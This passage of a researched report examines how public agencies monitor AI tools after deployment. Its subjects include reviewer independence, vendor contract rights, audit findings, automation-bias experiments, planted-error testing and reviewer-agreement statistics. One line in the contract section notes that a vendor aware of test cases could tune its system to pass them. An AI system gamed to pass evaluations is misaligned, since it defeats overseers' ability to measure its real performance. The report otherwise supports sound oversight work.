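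| Separate quality unit | Sampled summaries and their files | High, if former caseworkers staff it | Fairly high, if it reports outside the program | One examiner, plus a manager outside the program | Only if the plan grants it |
| Central AI office | Documents and test results for all systems; claim files on request | Low, though it knows AI well | Mixed, since it may also promote AI | Low for reading documents, high for reading outputs | Often, by finding that a use breaks the rules |
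| Vendor | Model changes and other customers' faults; claim files only if the agency shares them | Usually low | Very low | Part of the contract price | Can roll back or switch off the model, but has little incentive to |
| Outside body | Whatever the agency and vendor provide | Varies | Highest, though a funder may limit the scope | High for each audit | Usually none; can recommend or publish |

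Most of the people who know that a missing scan can decide a claim work in the claims program, where suspending the tool means a growing backlog. A data scientist in the central AI office has less to lose from a suspension but might pass a summary that leaves out the scan. The reviewer in the invented plan is an experienced claims examiner in a quality unit, because such an examiner knows the claims work and is somewhat independent of the program. The examiner loses that independence if the unit reports to the head of the program, and a small agency may not have a quality unit.

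The central office would struggle to read outputs for the whole agency. If it covered 20 systems and read 50 outputs a day from each, it would need 19 full-time examiners, who together would have to understand disability law, hiring and building maintenance. The office is much better suited to noticing patterns across systems. For instance, if three programs report more errors in the same week, the cause may be a model that all three rent.

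The reviewer needs the vendor's information about model changes and other customers' complaints. But the vendor is a poor judge of whether its product is failing, because it has an interest in keeping its contract.

Most of these candidates cannot stop the system on their own and must first persuade someone with the authority to start the discontinuation plan that Vought requires.

### Why oversight often ends with approval

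Agencies already have independent reviewers for privacy and cybersecurity, and could ask similar units to oversee AI. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) examines whether such units suit AI. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials for the paper, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a city.

The officials described separate units or individuals responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project staff consulted them when starting a project, processing a new kind of data, adding a feature or moving from a prototype to wider use. Staff did not generally treat oversight as a continuing process once a system was approved. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI specifically.

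An AI system can deteriorate without any of those events, for example when claimants with long COVID begin to apply for benefits. The agency's staff haven't changed the project, so they have no reason to call the compliance unit. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agencies need continuous supervision, which separate units and one-off approvals are unlikely to provide.

The veto also made relations with compliance teams adversarial, by officials' account, and led some officials to cut back their projects before showing them to those teams. If a quality unit could suspend the summarizing tool, caseworkers who like the tool might similarly stop reporting its mistakes. The agency can reduce this risk by having software draw the sample of cases, so that the unit doesn't depend on program staff to hand them over.

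Officials who worked in joint steering teams, where compliance staff helped manage the project, reported more success and smoother oversight, but these are their own judgments. All six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Six interviews in one country can't establish how common the pattern is, but M-25-21 has a similar weakness because it doesn't explicitly require independent review after launch.

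### What AI agents add to the work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as databases and email. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its summarizing tool with an agent that requests medical records, searches two databases, writes the summary and drafts a letter, taking about 20 steps per claim. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, about 2% of claims, or 20 a day, still include a wrong step. If examiners need a minute to check each step, they can each review 21 claims in seven hours instead of 50.

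An examiner who only compared the summary with the file would miss some of these errors. If the agent requests records from the wrong hospital, the right records never reach the file, and a summary that reports no recent treatment will match the file. The examiner can find the mistake only in a log of the agent's steps. By then the agent may have sent the letter, so the agency has to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval.

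Agents often work across departments, which makes it harder to find one reviewer who understands every step. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers the public's questions and needs coordination between the IT department, customer service and the unit that controls access to the data. And a compliance unit that reviews a few project changes a year could not keep up with an agent that produces thousands of events a day.

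Schmitz and colleagues therefore want to move much of the oversight into the departments that use the agents, with central coordination. They would keep some of it central because staff who supervise an agent every day may let it shape their own judgment. They also recommend separate monitoring tools for technical teams and subject experts, since current products tend to mix the two jobs. For example, a claims examiner should be able to see which hospital the agent contacted without interpreting a software trace. In offices that still do some work on paper or in old systems, the log will be incomplete, and people will have to check the missing parts by hand.

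These recommendations are sensible but untested. The interviews covered how agencies now oversee digital projects, and the researchers inferred from them what AI agents would require.

### What an agency can check without access to the model

Agencies often buy AI as a continuing service, so they don't have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They can still learn a lot by testing the system and checking its outputs. The benefits agency can compare summaries with claim files, rerun old claims after an update, submit pairs of claims that differ in a single detail, and check whether some groups get worse results.

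Finding out why the results differ is harder. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an outside audit of how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, shortlisted job seekers for employers. The agency's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

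For full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the 0.80 that US employment regulators use as a rough sign of adverse impact. There was no such gap for part-time jobs, and the overall figures looked fair, with women making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The agency could have calculated these figures from its own records, without the vendor's help.

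Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the gap. It might have come from the mix of candidates, TalentClue's filtering or the analysts' choices. The vendor did not give the agency or the audit team its matching and ranking methods, the weight it gave each factor, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. Nobody recorded which candidates the platform left out of its results, so the agency could not check whether they differed from the candidates it saw.

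Better access to TalentClue would have solved only part of the problem, because Barcelona Activa's own records had large gaps. Its analysts turned each vacancy into search terms and could filter candidates by sex and age, but they did not record the terms, when they used the filters, or why they included or rejected a candidate. The agency also did not systematically collect employers' later decisions, and about 24% of records had no information on gender.

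The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the data. With proper records, the agency could have ruled out some of these explanations within a day.

The audit also shows the limits of an outside reviewer. Its funding restricted it to bias and fairness, and its results appeared almost four years after the data ended. During the period it covered, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so an audit of a single year could have been misleading. Galdón-Clavell recommends that the agency monitor the system continuously, with support from independent evaluators. Eticas, the organization behind the audit, does this kind of work and so has an interest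 in the recommendation, but the missing records still strongly support it.

### Which rights the contract should secure

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets out the terms that federal agencies need. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

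The contract must allow the agency to evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it defines itself. The data should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor, since a vendor that knows the test cases could tune its system to pass them. The benefits agency might set aside 500 old claims with known errors and never send the vendor the answers. It would also need to stop the vendor from keeping the claims after the test.

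Vendors must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations. OMB also lets the vendor do the testing when that is most appropriate, provided the agency oversees it closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce. Agencies without data scientists will find this option attractive, but they are also the least able to check the vendor's work.

The memorandum is weaker on updates. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. It tells agencies only to "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. A benefits agency could therefore comply with M-25-22 and still not learn that the vendor had introduced a new model until the system's error rate changed.

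OMB doesn't explicitly require access to logs either. Agencies must have processes to keep the components needed for monitoring available for as long as necessary, and an agency could reasonably argue that those components include logs. Listing the records in the contract would be safer: each input and output, the time, the model version and the instructions that accompanied the request. The agency can store the inputs and outputs itself, but it usually has to get the version and any hidden instructions from the vendor.

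In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, introduced a more specific clause for large language models. It applies to new GSA solicitations where the language model is a material feature and handles government data directly. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that other software can read. These records would help an examiner find the request to the wrong hospital, if the system recorded it.

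FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause also lets the government run its own automated assessments and suspend the model at any time. The clause covers notices of model changes, but Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may depend on another company for that information. If the benefits agency buys its tool from a contractor that rents a model from another company, the notice has to pass through both companies.

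Ownership of the logs remains a problem. The clause protects government data, including "Data Outputs", but GSA excluded metadata and logs from its definition of that term, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency may therefore be able to read an audit trail during the contract but have no clear right to keep all the records afterwards.

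An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted metadata and most logs as government data. It also required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days' access to a major new model before withdrawing the old one. An examiner who checked 50 of the new model's summaries each working day could check about 1,050 in that time, almost enough to distinguish a 4% error rate from the old model's 2%. An agency can still try to negotiate such a trial period.

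### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. It chose the cases for variety, so they do not show how common a problem is across the government. The contracts also predate OMB's M-25-22, so they illustrate the need for better terms but can't show whether OMB's terms work.

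The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one. That choice limited the terms about AI it could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

FEMA also bought a system that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA had not secured certain data rights, so it could not share the outputs with other federal and state partners. Those partners might have been useful reviewers, since a state official who has visited a damaged street can tell whether the assessment is right.

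Agencies sometimes acquire AI without planning to. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warns that buying AI this way, without specific terms, can increase the risk of unexpected costs and model drift. A reviewer then has no agreed level of performance to monitor against.

Agencies can correct some of these mistakes in later contracts. Officials at Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in images, said its early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. They were adding metrics and performance requirements to later ones.

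Contract terms are of little use without people who can apply them. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO that they had trouble getting access to technical experts and choosing methods to test AI before and after buying it. None of the four agencies required staff to systematically record lessons from AI purchases. GAO recommended that all four start doing so, and they agreed.

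### Three working arrangements

GSA's *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) promises additional testing, human review and continuous monitoring for the face-matching software in Login.gov, which people use to prove their identity to government services. An agency could assign such work to reviewers inside the program, to a central unit, or to both.

**Program staff can review the system themselves.** The main advantage is that they can notice problems a central office might miss if it looked only at an overall accuracy figure. Officials on FEMA's damage-assessment team, for example, noticed that the model had trouble distinguishing between types of dwellings, and they expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed advice on to the vendor.

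But according to GAO, the officials did not document what they had told the vendor. FEMA renewed the service for another 12 months, and colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about the weaknesses. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. Program review also depends on having enough experts in each program. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, specialists oversee the vendor of a system that detects unusual network activity, but officials had trouble getting access to data scientists and reported delays. A program that reviews its own tool also has an interest in keeping it.

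**A central unit** can test models once for many agencies. GSA has done this for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' chatbots. Its staff run leading models through performance tests and compare the results over time, so they can notice when a new version costs more without performing better. They cannot tell the benefits agency whether summaries of disability claims are accurate, because the tests don't use the agency's claims or its definition of a serious error.

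Central bodies also tend to review documents. At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, an AI Governance Board meets at least quarterly to review impact assessments, approve projects' progress and consider waivers, as OPM explains in its compliance plan. The board can reject a poor assessment, but an impact assessment doesn't contain next month's errors. GSA's *SI governance* describes a similar division of work, with an officer who sets up processes for measuring performance, a board that makes decisions, and a committee that handles new use cases. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use instead of "AI" in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.)

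A central unit makes more sense where there is little to monitor. The National Archives (NARA) planned a team under its Chief AI Officer to decide whether each use case is high-impact. It reported no high-impact uses at the time and expected few (NARA, 2025), so a separate output reviewer in every program would probably waste money.

**Program review with central re-checking.** Australia's policy comes close to this arrangement, with named owners and a central register of review dates. The US Department of Labor has a more limited version. According to FedScoop, it uses a form to describe how it follows the practices for high-impact AI, keeps the form in a secure repository, and reviews it on an ongoing basis. In both cases the check can reveal a missed review or safeguard, but someone would have to re-examine the outputs to find out whether the program judged them correctly.

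The benefits agency could do that with little staff time. Each day, software would send five of the examiner's 50 summaries to a second examiner outside the program, without the first examiner's verdicts. Over 20 working days, the second examiner would review 100 summaries, which would take a little over 13 hours. If 10% of summaries contain a minor error, about ten of the 100 should have one. The agency would soon notice if the first examiner was missing half of them.

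The same check would reveal almost nothing about serious errors because, at a rate of 0.2%, the second examiner would see one only about every five months. The agency would need to slip old summaries with known serious errors into the first examiner's queue, and exclude them when calculating the tool's error rate.

This arrangement takes more work than program review alone and can blur responsibility, because each examiner may rely on the other to catch a mistake. For a tool that affects 1,000 claims a day, 13 hours a month is a small amount of time to spend finding out whether the reviews are any good. The program's own review is enough for the press office's drafting software.

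The plan also needs a rule for disagreements between examiners. If the program's examiner calls an omission minor and the second examiner calls it serious, the agency should count it as serious until the accountable official decides. Otherwise the program could stay below the threshold of six serious errors by disputing what counts as serious.

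## How well do human reviewers catch errors?

The sample sizes worked out earlier assume that an examiner who reads a bad summary will notice what is wrong with it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-guided checks on US food-benefit cases, assumes that reviewers correct only 80% of the errors that the AI correctly flags. That figure is a guess, and it applies to reviewers who are told where to look, which the disability examiner is not. In experiments with wrong AI advice, people have often done much worse than 80%, although clinicians correcting draft notes have done better.

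### Two ways to accept a bad output

A caseworker with automation bias may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or may follow its advice even though the file contradicts it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on decision aids, while having to answer to others for the result made them rely less. This supports giving reviewers protected hours and sending their results to someone who will ask about them.

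Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes. A caseworker who thinks people with back pain exaggerate might accept a summary without checking it when it makes a back pain claim look weak, and check the file only when the summary makes the claim look strong.

Automation bias and selective review would look different in review records. With automation bias, the approval rate stays high even when the outputs get worse. A selective reviewer could have a normal approval rate but would mostly correct outputs in one direction for one group of claimants. Neither pattern is proof. For example, the corrections may run in one direction because the tool itself makes more mistakes about that group. To tell the difference, the agency needs cases where it already knows the answer.

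### Experiments with officials and caseworkers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran some of the best-known early experiments, in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. When the researchers later repeated the design with civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, they did not find this pattern.

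Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system with Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*. The officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. An experienced officer may therefore correct a foolish recommendation, but may also ignore a sound one that challenges a prejudice.

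*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. One group of 460 worked alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

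The warning had no visible effect, since participants followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favored women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. But even when the AI's grades clearly favored one applicant, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

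Thirteen participants later gave interviews or joined workshops. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A benefits agency could fix both problems cheaply by writing down what justifies rejecting an output and sending examiners the results of appeals in cases they reviewed. The interviews also showed that participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and a reviewer whose manager wants the backlog cleared may do the same.

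The experiment closest to benefits work is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers had set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

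| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the inaccurate chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But on easy questions, the ones the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Many presumably gave up a correct answer they would have reached on their own. Teaching caseworkers the rules won't prevent this, since they seem to have known them already. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%, so they also rejected much correct advice. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

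Caseworkers in the experiment were asked not to look anything up, whereas in a real office they could open the manual. Even so, the experiment suggests that a tool can improve decisions overall while the people using it catch few of its mistakes. Agencies tend to treat overall improvement and error detection as a single question.

### Experts, and text written by language models

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,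 the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

So an agency should give output review to its senior examiners, but it shouldn't expect their seniority to prevent missed errors. In the experiment, the first wrong suggestion came after ten correct ones, whereas an examiner checking a tool that makes serious errors in 0.2% of its summaries sees about 500 sound summaries for each bad one.

AI errors can also mislead people who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored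 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the loss without preventing it.

The information reviewers see on the screen can affect how well they perform. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who did not see these cues (95% confidence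 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. An agency that copied the traffic light would also have to check the cases marked green, because the light could be green when all three models had missed the same omission.

Some displays make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants who were shown a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. When the researchers built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a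 display.

Explanations have a similarly weak record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. For the disability tool, the most useful display is probably a link from each statement in the summary to the page of the claim file it came from. These links won't lead an examiner to a diagnosis the summary left out, so the invented plan has the examiner read the file first.

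Under good conditions, review removes most errors. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomized trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model, contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually identified these, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The reviewers in both studies were clinicians with relevant training. Omissions were probably still harder to catch, as *For the record* points out.

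Careful correction also takes time. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-drafted replies to patients with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). An agency that expects a tool to free up enough staff time for review should first measure whether the tool saves time.

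### Green's argument, and the replies to it

If people are unreliable at catching errors, a rule that requires them to do so may do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case for this view. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around this restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

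Green first claims that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and their departures are harsher for Black defendants. Green finds a deeper difficulty in the task itself, which is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

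The second claim is that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, judges' discretion has not fixed its errors. The agency can also cite human oversight to defend the tool against criticism, and blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

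A Dutch public register's entry for Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers, stresses that caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this reassurance "comforting but shaky", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept outputs that look objective.

Green still wants people to oversee government algorithms, but before using one, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. OMB's rules already avoid part of the problem, since a federal system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, but they don't require evidence that the person catches errors.

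Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied child welfare screeners whose tool had displayed some erroneous risk scores, and the staff overrode many of them, as Green acknowledges. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the UK public sector, a participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. The participant thought the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. Anecdotes like this one include only errors that someone caught, so they don't show how often reviewers miss them.

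Given the mixed evidence, Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommends testing human oversight in each setting and not relying on it where it fails. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes the same argument about the EU's AI Act, and warns against expecting people to improve with practice. In the experiment it describes, participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

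How well Green's argument applies also depends on the kind of review. Green defines "human oversight" as a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. That includes a caseworker who reads a summary before making a decision, but not an examiner who checks a random sample the next morning, and that examiner could supply the evidence Green wants agencies to produce. The argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can check them at the time. Checking a summary against the claim file mainly takes time, so Green's pessimism applies there only if the agency doesn't provide that time.

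Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments. The examiner who reads the claim file first does something similar. Caseworkers would lose more time this way, because the summary saves them little if they read the whole file first.

Reviewers also need to know whether their job is to redo the AI's work or to supervise it. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked participants to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most participants began regrading all the tests by hand. Redoing the work is the right method for an examiner with a sample of 50, but a supervisor responsible for 1,000 outputs a day can't do that and needs training in where the tool tends to fail and where a failure would do the most harm.

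### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so an agency can't simply use a detection rate from one of them. It can measure its own rate by planting errors, as suggested earlier for testing the first examiner. A colleague outside the program might remove a diagnosis from the summary of one closed claim and change a date in another. The examiner knows that some summaries contain planted errors but not which ones, and caseworkers never see the altered summaries.

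An average of two planted errors a day would just fit into the examiner's seven hours and give 40 in a 20-day period. If the examiner catches 30 of them, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. If the examiner also found three real errors in that period, the best estimate is that the sample contained four. This estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones, so planted omissions and planted inventions need separate scores.

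When examiners miss errors, the review plan is less likely to detect that a system's error rate is too high. At a serious error rate of 0.6%, three times the tolerated rate, an examiner who caught every serious error would reach the threshold of six in just over half of 20-day periods. An examiner who caught only half of the errors would reach it in about one period in twelve.

The agency can also use seeds to detect selective adherence. It plants the same error in summaries for two groups of claimants, in otherwise similar files, and compares how often examiners catch it. To distinguish a 75% detection rate from a 50% one with the usual 80% power, the agency needs about 55 seeds per group, which takes nearly three months at two seeds a day.

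### Agreement between two reviewers

The second examiner described earlier, who re-checks 100 summaries every 20 working days, provides another measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the two examiners reach the following verdicts, counting both minor and serious errors.

| | Second examiner: error | Second examiner: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner: error | 6 | 2 | 8 |
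| First examiner: no error | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 94 summaries, which sounds excellent. But since both pass most summaries, they would agree on most of them even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both examiners would find an error, 0.08 × 0.10, plus the probability that neither would, 0.92 × 0.90. The total is 0.836, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.63. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the first examiner had passed all 100 summaries without reading them, the two would still have agreed on 90, but kappa would be 0.

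A low kappa may mean that one examiner is careless or that the definition of an error is vague, so the agency should have the two examiners discuss the six summaries they disagreed on before it blames anyone. A high kappa does not prove accuracy, because two examiners who both trust fluent prose will miss the same omissions. Seeded errors can reveal these shared misses, because the agency knows which errors it planted.

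### Override rates and time per item

Many systems automatically record how often staff reject or change an output. The rate is cheap to collect and hard to interpret, because it mixes three quantities:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those overridden) + (share that are right × share of those overridden)

Three offices could each report that staff override 2% of outputs.

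| Office | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful staff | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Bad tool, inattentive staff | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Bad tool, staff overriding at random | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. European and British data protection authorities warn that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Green objects that people often override outputs they should have accepted, so more overrides can make decisions worse. Setting staff a quota would raise the rate without necessarily improving decisions. To interpret the rate, the agency has to check a sample of both accepted and overridden outputs against the files. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

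With drafts, the equivalent measures are how often staff use the text and how much of it they change. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) measured use from the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used AI drafts 19.4% of the time. The system had drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so low use doesn't show that the drafts were bad. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots edited nearly all drafts before sending them. Researchers often measure edits by edit distance, roughly the number of characters or words that differ. A large edit distance doesn't show that a reviewer caught the errors, because a caseworker could rewrite every sentence for style and still omit a diagnosis that the tool left out.

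Time per item is most informative at the extremes. Nobody can compare a summary with a 60-page file in 20 seconds. Plotting review time against file length also helps, since an examiner who spends eight minutes on every claim, whether the file has ten pages or 300, is probably not reading the long files. An experienced examiner, or one with a better screen, may find the same errors sooner, so the agency should look at the detection rate for seeded errors before it tells anyone to slow down.

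None of these experiments tested how often to rotate reviewers, but the same records can help the agency decide. If examiners catch 80% of seeded errors in the morning and 55% in the last hour, they need shorter sessions. If the rate declines over several months, a period of ordinary casework without the tool might restore their skill and their suspicion of its outputs. But rotating people every week would make the tool's error rate harder to track, because examiners' standards differ.

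## What have auditors found when they checked?

Planted errors and second examiners help only an agency that already has a reviewer and keeps the reviewer's verdicts. In 2026, federal watchdogs examined how the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Pentagon and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversee their AI, and often found these basics missing. The three audits rely mainly on documents, interviews and survey answers, so they can show whether an agency was able to notice bad outputs, but not how many there were.

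### Veterans Affairs: clinical notes from a general chatbot

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots for work that may involve patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in visit details, add an instruction (a prompt), and get a draft entry for the medical record. The department's Office of Inspector General examined this practice in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026).

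The inspectors could not determine how widely clinicians used the chatbots this way because VA had no means of measuring it. Instead, they looked at an app where staff shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes. People choose which prompts to share, so these proportions may not hold for all chatbot use. But the practice clearly extended beyond a few enthusiasts, since VA's discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days.

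The wording of a prompt can affect how many errors a chatbot's draft contains, and VA did not test or curate the prompts its clinicians used. To illustrate the risk, the inspectors cite an outside study of AI-written clinical documents. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. Of those omissions, 17% were major, which is about 0.6% of relevant sentences. The share of notes with a major omission would be higher, since each note has many sentences. VA had no comparable figures for its own chatbots.

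VA did not classify either chatbot as high-impact, so it did not apply OMB's minimum practices to them. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasized that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

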